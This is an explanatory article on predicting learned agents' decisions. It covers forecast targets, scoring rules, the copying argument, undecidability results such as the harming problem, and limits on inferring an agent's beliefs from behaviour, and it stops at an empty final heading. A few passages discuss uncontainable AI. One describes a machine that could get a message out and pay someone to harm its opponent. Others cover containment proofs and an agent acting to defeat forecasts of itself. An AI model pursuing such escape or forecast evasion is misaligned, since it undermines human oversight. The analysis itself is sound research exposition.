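# Predicting the decisions of learned agents: individual actions, outcome distributions and control

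## What it means to predict an agent's decision

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training. Game-playing programs are learned agents, and so are many robot controllers and the language models that now answer customers, browse the web and write software. Nobody specified what such a system should do in each situation, so the people who build it or rely on it often want to predict what it will do. Whether they can depends a good deal on what exactly they want to predict and what they can observe.

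Researchers call the agent's rule its policy. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained several agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each agent's policy takes the current board and returns a probability for each possible move, perhaps 0.9 for "up" and small numbers for the other directions.

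A language-model agent has the same structure. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines its policy as a map from the whole interaction history $h$ to a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ for each action $a$. The actions consist mostly of tokens, the short fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. A string of tokens can form a message to a customer or a call to a tool such as a search engine. The model usually sits inside a program that writes its prompts, manages its memory and routes its tool calls. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts that program as part of the policy and the tools as part of the environment, so two products built on the same model can be different agents.

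The agent must still pick one action from the list of probabilities. Under greedy choice, it always takes the action with the highest probability. Otherwise, it draws an action at random according to the probabilities. In a language model, a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a temperature of zero means greedy choice.

### Four things to forecast

Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to handle complaints, and a customer has just asked for a refund. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $A_1$ the agent's next action, $A_2$ the one after it, and so on.

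An observer may want only the next action. The quantity is then

$$P(A_1 = a \mid h),$$

and if the observer sees exactly what the agent sees, this is simply the policy's own number, $\pi(a \mid h)$. Somebody has to decide what counts as the same action, though. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the name of the tool an agent calls from the details it fills in, on the hypothesis that repeated runs agree far more on the tools than on the details. "The agent will open the refund tool" is a safer forecast than "the agent will refund €41.50 and give late delivery as the reason".

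A sequence forecast covers the next $L$ actions in order:

$$P(A_1 = a_1, A_2 = a_2, \dots, A_L = a_L \mid h).$$

*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) uses this target in training. The language model receives the history so far and a request to list its next few actions. The correct answer is the actions that actually followed in the run.

An event is a yes-or-no fact about a run. Let $g$ equal 1 when the thing in question happens and 0 when it does not, and let $S_k$ be the situation in which the agent takes action $A_k$. The chance that the event occurs within $L$ steps is

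$$P\big(g(S_k, A_k) = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \le L \mid h\big).$$

Chung and colleagues used a harmless event in their experiments. They painted one random empty square of the Sokoban board blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Predicting whether a self-driving car will run a red light in the next minute has the same form. An event forecast doesn't specify when the event happens within the time limit or which actions lead to it, so many different sequences of actions count as the event occurring.

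The outcome distribution, finally, gives the probability of each result over many runs. For the complaints agent it might be 80% refund granted, 15% refused and 5% passed to a human. If $\tau$ is a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of situations and actions in one run, and $f(\tau)$ is the result it ends in, then

$$P(Y = y) = \sum_{\tau:\, f(\tau) = y} P(\tau).$$

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) forecast the chance that a language model would give the same answer if someone ran the same question again. They count two runs as agreeing when the final answers match, even if the reasoning differs. An average contains less information than a distribution. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) follows the usual practice of defining a policy's value as its average reward over trajectories.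 On that measure, an agent that always performs acceptably can tie with one that usually performs very well but occasionally deletes the database.

### Why the policy alone is not enough

It is tempting to think that anyone who holds the complete policy already holds the agent's future. The probability of a trajectory shows why this is wrong. It is a product with two factors for every step:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\; P(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k),$$

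where $o_{k+1}$ is what the agent observes after its $k$-th action. The policy supplies the first factor. The second belongs to the environment, which here includes the customer and the order database. As Chung and colleagues point out, even an observer with access to the policy cannot directly compute the distribution of future actions, because the future situations are unknown.

Suppose the complaints agent looks up an order, and the database will return either "delivered" or "lost". The policy gives a 10% chance of a refund after "delivered" and 95% after "lost". An observer who knows the policy perfectly but nothing about the database can only say that the chance of a refund is between 10% and 95%. If the observer also knows that 20% of such orders are lost, the chance is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 27%.

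Even when both factors are known, the sum can have too many terms to compute directly. With ten possible replies after each action, fifty actions produce $10^{50}$ different histories of replies. In practice, one runs the agent many times in a simulated environment and counts how often each outcome occurs.

An observer's predictions therefore depend on which of four kinds of access are available. The most common is a record of past behaviour, which is all that an ordinary chatbot customer has. An observer with the weights, the numbers that training has set inside the network, can run the policy on any situation that can be written down, and so can answer questions such as "what if the database returned this?". Internal states are the intermediate values that the network computes before choosing an action, and they may contain traces of a plan before the agent acts on it. A simulator stands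 in for the environment and supplies its responses to the agent's actions, which the policy alone does not. Chung and colleagues compared predictions from internal states with predictions from simulation in Sokoban. They note that a simulator that matched the environment perfectly would give the exact distribution of future actions without a trained predictor, but they regard this as impractical in most settings.

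Computing power matters as well as access. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's unpredictability as the best average score that any predictor within a fixed computing budget can reach. A system can then be unpredictable for a small predictor and quite predictable for a larger one. This definition seems sound, but it makes the claim "this agent is unpredictable" incomplete unless the predictor is specified.

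### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. It is a harsh measure for sequences. Chung and colleagues, for example, count a five-action forecast as correct only if all five actions match. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a forecaster who assigns the correct action a 51% probability gets the same score as one who assigns it 99%.

Scoring rules for probabilities fix this. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the two most common. The logarithmic score is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability that the event occurs and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and both rules are strictly proper, meaning that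 forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true beliefs.

Even a perfect forecaster can score above zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knows this and always forecasts a 70% chance of heads averages 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.61 on the logarithmic score, and nobody can do better without further information. A rival who always forecasts 90% has worse averages, 0.25 and 0.76, but gets the better score whenever the coin lands heads, so a single toss favors the worse forecaster 70% of the time.

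One case cannot settle whether a forecast of 70% was good, because the forecast also allowed a 30% chance that the event would not happen. Only a collection of cases can count against the forecast, and the collection has to be larger than one might expect. Even in 100 independent cases, an event with a true probability of 70% will occur anywhere from about 61 to 79 times, 95% of the time. US presidential elections are much scarcer than that. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates that a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. A forecaster who calls 55% correctly needs 559 elections.

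Agents are easier to study than elections because one can usually run them again. But a thousand runs of an agent on one task may provide very little evidence about how well a forecaster will do on other tasks. Grimmer and colleagues show a similar limit in election forecasting, where fifty state results from one election provide much less information than fifty separate elections would, because forecast errors are correlated across states.

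A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance actually happen. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) distinguishes many versions of calibration, several of which are equivalent when the outcome is yes or no. For such outcomes, a single plot of observed frequency against stated probability is enough to check calibration. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) may not be calibrated. It monitors a language-model agent and stops the run once it puts the chance of success, or of failure, above 80%. A calibrated predictor would be right in at least 80% of those stopped runs, but the reported accuracies are 74% and 77%.

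A forecaster can also be calibrated without helping anyone decide which tasks to check, for example by always answering "70%" for an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore separately measure discrimination, which is how often a success received a higher confidence than a failure. They asked agents built on 15 language models to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but discrimination had not noticeably improved on GAIA, a set of web research and file-handling tasks.

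### How small errors add up

Suppose an observer predicts each action of an agent correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of predicting five actions in a row correctly is $0.95^5$, or 77%. For fifty actions, it is $0.95^{50}$, or 8%. To have an even chance of predicting all fifty correctly, the observer would need 98.6% accuracy on each action.

Independence is a simplifying assumption here, and real errors often cluster. If all the errors fell in the same few runs, the observer could predict all fifty actions correctly in as many as 95% of runs. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible, every run of fifty would contain at least one error. We can therefore infer very little about long sequences from single-step accuracy alone.

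An agent's outcome can be predictable even when its individual actions are not. Suppose an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner, ten squares right and ten up, choosing at random among the shortest routes. There are 184,756 such routes, so a forecast of the exact route will almost always fail, but a forecast of the final square will always succeed. Language models can show a weaker version of this. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature zero. The runs differed, but overall accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points. This was one system on one test, and we cannot tell from stable overall accuracy which questions the system will get wrong next time.

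A forecast can fail for any of four reasons. The designers may have added randomness on purpose, as when a language model samples its next token, so that even full knowledge of the policy gives only the probability of each action. The observer may lack information on which the action depends, such as the customer's next reply. Small differences may grow until they change an action, as in chaotic systems. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) names rounding and hardware differences as reasons why an agent with a fixed history and no deliberate randomness can still behave inconsistently. Finally, the observer may have all the necessary information but lack the computing power to work out the action before the agent takes it.

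## Can a less capable observer predict a more capable agent?

An observer can have all the relevant information and still lack the ability to predict what an agent will do. A weak chess player watching a strong one sees the whole board but usually cannot predict the strong player's next move. Some writers on AI argue from cases like this that a less capable observer can never fully predict a more capable agent.

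Their standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, as *Chess and Informatics* records. Engineers wrote most of Deep Blue's rules by hand, so it was not a learned agent, but the argument does not depend on where a player's skill comes from. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a short version named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Spelled out, it consists of four statements that cannot all be true:

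1. The observer can name Deep Blue's move in every position before Deep Blue makes it.
2. An observer who can name a move can also play it.
3. Anyone who plays Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. The observer plays worse than Deep Blue.

Statements 1 to 3 imply that the observer is as good as Deep Blue, which contradicts statement 4. So a weaker player cannot predict every move Deep Blue makes.

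In chess, it's hard to dispute that someone who can name a move can also play it, but elsewhere this can easily be false. A spectator who predicted every stroke of a tennis champion would still be unable to hit the ball that way, and the same goes for someone predicting a fast robot. The argument is about skill in deciding, and mostly doesn't apply to agents whose advantage is speed or precision of movement.

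Arbital also places two important limits on the claim. It applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, and only to observers who predict "without machine aid".

### More confident about the result than about the moves

The observer can still predict who will win. As people become more convinced of a chess program's strength, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will eventually win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

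*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how a less capable observer can predict a more capable agent. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur asked to guess the next move can only pick the best one they can find, so they would make the same guess for either player. Their belief that Kasparov is stronger changes the probability they give to a Kasparov win, but not their guesses about moves.

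Yudkowsky's other example is a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turn at any intersection but confidently expects to arrive. That confidence depends on believing that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets. If the driver secretly wanted to go to the beach, the passenger's forecast would be wrong, and the passenger, not knowing the city, could not tell from the first few turns.

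A comparison with a random player, which also comes from Yudkowsky, makes the logic clearer. An observer writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make in a position. A second program then draws its move at random from exactly those probabilities. The observer is now equally unsure about the next move of both players, but should expect very different results. If $W$ is a win and $a$ a possible move, then for either player

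$$P(W) = \sum_a P(a)\, P(W \mid a).$$

Both players have the same $P(a)$ but differ in $P(W \mid a)$, the chance that the player wins given that it chose move $a$. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked poor, the observer should suspect that the move has a strength they missed, whereas the same move from the random player is probably poor. The observer's probabilities for each move therefore do not include everything the observer believes about the game.

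Small probabilities of poor moves accumulate over a game. If the observer gives blunders a total probability of 2% in each position, a player that picks moves at random according to the observer's probabilities will blunder at least once in 55% of forty-move games.

Forecasts of results can also be wrong. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go, was comfortably winning its 2016 match against Lee Sedol when it lost the fourth game. In a commentary on the Future of Life Institute's website, Yudkowsky admitted that the loss surprised him. He suggested that machine play may often be partly superhuman and still have flaws that a human can learn to exploit.

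### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the copying argument as an impossibility proof. He calls an intelligent system unpredictable if even someone who knows its final goals cannot "precisely and consistently" foresee its individual actions. He supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

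The proof shows only that the observer cannot predict the agent's decisions "precisely and consistently", which means it will get at least one wrong. It doesn't show that the observer will make more than one error, or give a way to tell which decisions it will get wrong. Yampolskiy notes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence, but he offers no derivation or measurement.

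The proof is consistent with a less capable observer predicting most of a more capable agent's actions. Suppose an amateur loses to a master because of two moves in a 40-move game, but would have found the master's other 38 moves without help. The amateur predicts 95% of the master's moves and still loses. A forecaster with that accuracy would be very useful for many purposes.

The proof also equates being smart with making the right decisions, wherever those decisions come from. By that standard, a student who steals the answer sheet is as smart as the teacher who wrote it. This is a strange way to measure intelligence, and it matters because observers of AI systems can often obtain something close to a system's answers without working them out themselves.

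### Easy choices and copies

Some choices are easy for anyone to predict. A chess player in check may have only one legal reply, which a beginner can name. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where people who know the basic strategies can play perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against them. The article also notes that the machine is a physical object in a complicated world. If it could get a message out and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the observer would be wrong about which moves were available.

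An observer with a copy of the agent can use it to predict the agent's decisions, as someone who owns a second Deep Blue can give it the position and read off the move. A reader commenting on Arbital's page points out that one could also do Deep Blue's calculations by hand, though this would take impractically long. Both methods are consistent with the copying argument, because a person with a second Deep Blue can also play as well as Deep Blue. But they show that the argument is about unaided ability, and people who want to predict an AI system have little reason to work unaided.

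Anyone with a learned agent's weights can predict its actions by running a copy. The copy predicts the next action far better than the fiftieth, because later actions depend on how the environment responds. It also takes about as long to run as the original, unless it runs on faster hardware, so the observer may have to delay the agent's action until the copy has finished to get any advance warning.

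An observer can predict an agent's action by running a copy of the agent and still not know whether the action is good. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee all the strategies open to it. The agent is strongly uncontainable when it relies on facts they don't know, so that they would not recognize its strategy as successful even if they saw it in advance. Arbital compares this to showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century. A copy of the engineer would draw the same sketch, but the viewer still could not tell that the design would work.

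### Training an imitator

An observer without the weights can instead train a new network to imitate the agent. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale with Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that searches possible continuations and evaluates them with a neural network. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained networks to reproduce its evaluations without search. A prediction counted as correct if the network's highest-rated move was also Stockfish's.

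The networks tested for this had 9 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Those trained on the value of every legal move matched Stockfish's move in 63.0% of positions, those trained on the value of each position matched it in 58.5%, and those trained only on Stockfish's chosen moves matched it in 56.7%. Part of the difference comes from the quantity of data, since a position has about 30 legal moves to evaluate but only one chosen move. An observer who sees only an agent's actions has the same kind of data as the networks that matched Stockfish least often.

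Memorization explains little of this, because even the largest training set, ten times the size of the one used for these figures, contained only 14.7% of the test positions.

These imitators were much weaker players than Stockfish. A network of the same size, trained on ten times as many games, had a tournament rating of 2025, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish it imitated. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would score about 98% of the points in games between them. So an observer far below the agent's level could still predict about six moves in ten, which the copying argument allows because it rules out only perfect prediction.

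Larger networks came closer. The largest, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2299 in the same tournament and played at grandmaster level against humans online. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the remaining gap.

The imitators did much better on puzzles. The network that matched 63.0% of Stockfish's moves reproduced the entire solution of 83.3% of puzzles. Stockfish itself solves 99.8% of them, so matching the solution is almost the same as matching Stockfish. The imitators probably did better because puzzles have a clear right answer, even when it is hard for a person to find. In quieter positions, several moves can be about equally good. When moves tied exactly, the researchers arbitrarily picked one as Stockfish's choice, so some of the imitators' misses must involve choices that hardly matter.

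But 63% accuracy per move is too low to predict a whole game. If errors are independent, the observer will get five moves in a row right about 10% of the time, and forty in a row about once in a hundred million attempts.

A good imitator also needs a lot of data. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports that small program-like models predicted Stockfish's top move in 33.5% of cases, and a transformer did so in 30.3%. Ruoss and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on about 55 million positions and reached 58.5%. Few observers will have that many records of the agent they want to predict.

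### Unpredictable agents that are not more capable

An agent can be hard to predict without being better than the observer at anything. A random number generator is a simple example. Arbital also describes a program that searches possibilities people have difficulty handling, so its strategies may surprise them even though it is less competent than they are overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior can be seen this way.

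Failure to predict an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is superior. Conversely, the tic-tac-toe example shows that a superior agent may be unable to surprise anyone.

Vinge also made a much broader claim than the one about chess moves. In a 1993 essay, he argued that people could not foresee what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrived. Yampolskiy quotes a reply by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold". Bostrom expected, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable.

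Bostrom also proposed reasoning from values. If we know what the most powerful agents want, we can predict that the world will gradually fill with what they want, whichever route they take. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, added that we can at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't answer the copying argument. Bostrom's examples concern large-scale results and general tendencies, and he does not claim to predict individual decisions. Like the airport passenger, he relies on knowing what the agent wants. Nobody can yet check the forecast about space.

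### Rice's theorem and the harming problem

Other arguments against prediction start from theorems about computer programs and do not depend on who is smarter. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice greatly generalized this result in 1953. He proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others do not.

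*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the short proof. Suppose some program $q$ has a property that a silent program, one that never produces output, lacks. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we can build a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and, if that finishes, behaves exactly like $q$. The new program has the property if and only if $M$ halts on $w$. A general test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the silent program has the property and $q$ lacks it, the same proof works with the roles reversed.

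Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2021. They define the harming problem as deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm humans. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if it finishes, harms humans. This program causes harm exactly when the computation halts, so a general solution to the harming problem would again solve the halting problem.

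They then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. From this they conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let the machine act.

The theorem rules out a single method that is correct for all programs and all inputs, with no limit on running time. The question of what a particular system will do in a particular situation still has a correct answer, and the theorem does not rule out finding it.

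Fixing the agent, however, does not always remove the problem. A single program that can run any other program can be given every hard case as an input, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that their machine is such a program. Even a fixed program with a fixed input can be hard to predict if there is no time limit. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Whether it will ever do so depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem. Whether it will do so within a million steps can be settled by running it for a million steps, and when Pérez-Acle did this, the program did not perform the forbidden action.

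### What a time limit changes

Pérez-Acle proves that this holds in general. With a time limit, questions about what a program will do become decidable, because one can run the program until the limit. The event forecasts described earlier, such as whether an agent will do something within five steps, have such a limit.

The same theorem also limits how fast prediction can be. For any prediction method, one can write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method gives its answer well before the time limit, the program has time to do the opposite, and the prediction is wrong. So a method that is right about every program must, on some programs, take about as long as running them.

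Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small programs at random, and 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of those that performed it, and watching the first 32 missed 0.2%. Watching 128 steps missed none, regardless of program length. However, random programs are a poor model of trained agents, and an agent that could look up a forecast of its own behavior could make the forecast wrong by acting differently.

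Most learned agents run under some time limit. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input, and so always halts. A language model could produce tokens forever, but its operators cap the number. If they run the model in a loop as an agent, it is no longer guaranteed to halt unless they also limit the number of loops. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents that can write and run code in a general-purpose language. It accepts that bounded agents are decidable in principle, but argues against relying on this because they have too many possible states to check.

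How serious that objection is depends on the question. Melo and colleagues note that one could verify that a network never gives a certain output by testing every input, but there are $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, that is more than $10^{300}$ inputs. A single run is enough to find out what the network will do with an input it has already received. The guarantee against harm that Alfonseca and colleagues want must cover every possible input, but a prediction of the next action only has to cover the current one.

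Even a single run can take a lot of computation, so an observer may hope for a quicker way to predict the result. Turing wrote in 1950, in a passage quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues, that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that sometimes no calculation shorter than the run itself can predict the result. In Yampolskiy's summary, we cannot predict the complex behavior of programs without running them.

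This limit applies only to exact prediction, and it doesn't stop an observer who can run a copy of the agent. The smallest of the main networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained took 14.5 milliseconds per position on average, while Stockfish took 1,525. A network of that size can predict about six in ten of Stockfish's moves in roughly a hundredth of the computing time. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible physical processes become predictable when one ignores their small-scale details.

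## What past behaviour reveals about choices in new situations

Many observers cannot run a copy of the agent or train an imitator, and have only a record of its past behaviour. They can use the record to infer what the agent seems to want and believe, and then work out what a sensible agent with those aims and beliefs would do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and the airport passenger described earlier takes it towards the driver. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, whether or not bears actually hold that belief.

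*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) turns the method into a working definition, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it gives good predictions. But two different sets of beliefs can lead to the same predictions for every situation the agent has met so far and different predictions for new ones. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much this matters under a distribution shift in which an agent moves from an environment where people have observed it to one that has changed.

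### What the observer may assume

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment. Such a model calculates each variable from other variables and from hidden factors that occur with certain probabilities. In the model, an outside intervention, such as a drug that sets a patient's blood pressure, replaces the calculation for that variable with a fixed value.

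Bellot and colleagues make two main assumptions about the agent. The first is that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, where utility is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. The second, which they call grounding, is that the model is correct about the effects of every possible decision in the observed environment. Grounding might be reasonable for an agent that learned in that environment by trial and error. They also assume that the observer has unlimited data on these effects, including those of decisions the agent rarely takes.

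Without these generous assumptions, behaviour would reveal much less. Suppose an agent always prescribes the same pill. It may want patients to recover and expect the pill to cure them, or it may want them to stay ill and expect the pill to fail. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model, so nobody can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. Bellot and colleagues avoid this problem because their observer already knows the agent's goal and knows that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions. The observer still doesn't know what the agent believes would happen if the environment changed.

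An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

### Two models that fit the same data

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, influences recovery. Patients belong to five equally common groups that differ in traits such as fitness, and neither the agent nor the observer can see which group a patient belongs to.

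In the observed environment, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the agent prescribes B. Suppose a hospital wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows which treatments cure each group, without and with the second drug, according to two models the agent might have.

| Group | Usual blood pressure | Cured by, without the drug | Cured by, with the drug (model 1) | Cured by, with the drug (model 2) |
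|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |

Groups 1 and 4 are at level 1 anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them. The two models differ only in their predictions for the other three groups, which nobody has observed at that level. Under model 1, the expected utility is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the agent prescribes B. Under model 2, it is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so the agent prescribes A.

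Both models fit the old data perfectly, so even an observer who knows everything about the old environment cannot tell which one the agent has. The agent's choice may still be fully determined by a belief that has never affected anything it did.

### The exact condition

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any change that fixes some variables $Z$ at a value $z$. Let $c$ be what the agent sees in the new situation. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

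$$\frac{m_d\, s_d}{s_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\, s_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{s_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

These quantities all come from the observed environment, and the subscript shows which decision the agent took. $m_d$ is the average utility after decision $d$ in cases where $c$ and $z$ already held, and $s_d$ is the share of all cases like this. $u_d$ is the share of cases in which $Z$ had some other value. These cases provide no direct evidence about what would happen if $Z$ were $z$.

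The first fraction is the lowest utility of $d$ under any fitting model. It assumes that every unseen case would show $c$ and bring no utility, so $u_d$ appears in the denominator but not in the numerator. The second fraction is the highest utility of $d^*$ under any fitting model, with every unseen case counted as a full success. If the first fraction is larger than the second, the agent will not choose $d^*$. The agent is strongly predictable if one decision beats all the others in this way.

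This condition is necessary. Whenever it fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the data but lead to opposite preferences, so a better analysis of the same data would not determine which preference the agent has.

In the medical example, the agent sees nothing about individual patients, so $c$ drops out and both denominators equal 1. Before the second drug, 40% of patients were at level 1, and treatment B cured all of them. With the drug, B's expected utility is at least 0.4, and at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 if B also cures everyone else. Treatment A cured half of the patients at level 1, so its expected utility is between 0.2 and 0.8. B's worst case minus A's best case is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's worst case minus B's best case is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither number is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

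If a share $p$ of patients were at level 1 in the observed environment, the condition for ruling out the worse treatment simplifies to a difference of more than $(1-p)/p$ between the two treatments' cure rates among those patients. For $p = 0.4$ the difference would have to exceed 1.5, but cure rates can differ by at most 1, so better results for B would not have helped. For $p = 0.9$, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough. The theorem is most useful when the "new" situation was already common in the old environment.

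The condition also does not depend on how often the agent chose each treatment. Someone who ran a clinical trial of A and B without ever observing the agent would get the same bounds. Given the two assumptions, the agent's record is useful only because it shows what each decision leads to, and the agent's preferences in the old environment add no information.

### Tighter and looser bounds

If a change fixes several variables at once, data from additional environments, such as experiments that fixed only some of those variables, can tighten the bounds. Knowledge of causes can tighten them even more. Suppose the observer knows that, in the agent's model, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. The recovery rates of patients who are naturally at level 1 then apply to anyone at that level. A cures half of these patients and B cures all of them, so the agent will certainly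 prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues show that a more general assumption of this kind also tightens the bounds.

The paper then relaxes its main assumptions. The agent's beliefs about the observed environment might be slightly wrong, or it might only approximately maximise utility, in which case the observer can rule out a decision only if it is worse by more than some margin. The agent might also pursue a proxy, its own concept of health, which usually but not always applies to patients who are healthy by the measured outcome. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, no prediction is possible.

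How well the observer can predict the agent also depends on the kind of change. If the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out either treatment, whatever the data show. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is in the new population makes the agent somewhat more predictable. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other in the agent's model. The observer can rule out the other treatment only if this number is positive.

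| Case | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs about old environment wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy that counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older population, 90% at level 1 instead of 40% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Change of unknown kind | −1 | −1 |

The numbers for the older population are not exact limits, so the agent may be more predictable there than they suggest.

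All these bounds describe worst cases, including models that most people would find far-fetched. In model 2, for instance, raising blood pressure makes one group respond to A instead of B, and makes A work for another group that neither treatment cured before. An observer who considers such models unlikely could reasonably bet on B without proof. Bellot and colleagues call the fact that their results are not probabilistic a possible limitation. They also assume that no variable feeds back on itself, which is a serious restriction for agents whose actions change what they see next.

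### Fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an agent's behaviour shows that it considers its decisions fair. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if that person would have had the same expected utility as a member of another group, such as the other sex. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, and the agent's behaviour always leaves a range of possible values, of width 1 and including zero, for the difference in utility according to the agent's model. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent considers a decision unfair, or that it considers the decision even roughly fair. Behaviour does narrow the range under another definition, which compares outcomes when only the protected attribute changes and everything else stays fixed.

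Behaviour also puts bounds on the harm an agent expects from a decision. The paper defines harm as making someone worse off than a default decision would have. Suppose the default treatment cures 40% of patients and a new one cures 60%. The agent may believe that the new treatment cures everyone the default would have cured, and so expect no harm. At the other extreme, it may believe that the new treatment fails exactly the 40% whom the default would have cured. The observer can tell only that the harm the agent expects is between 0 and 0.4.

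### Agents tested in many environments

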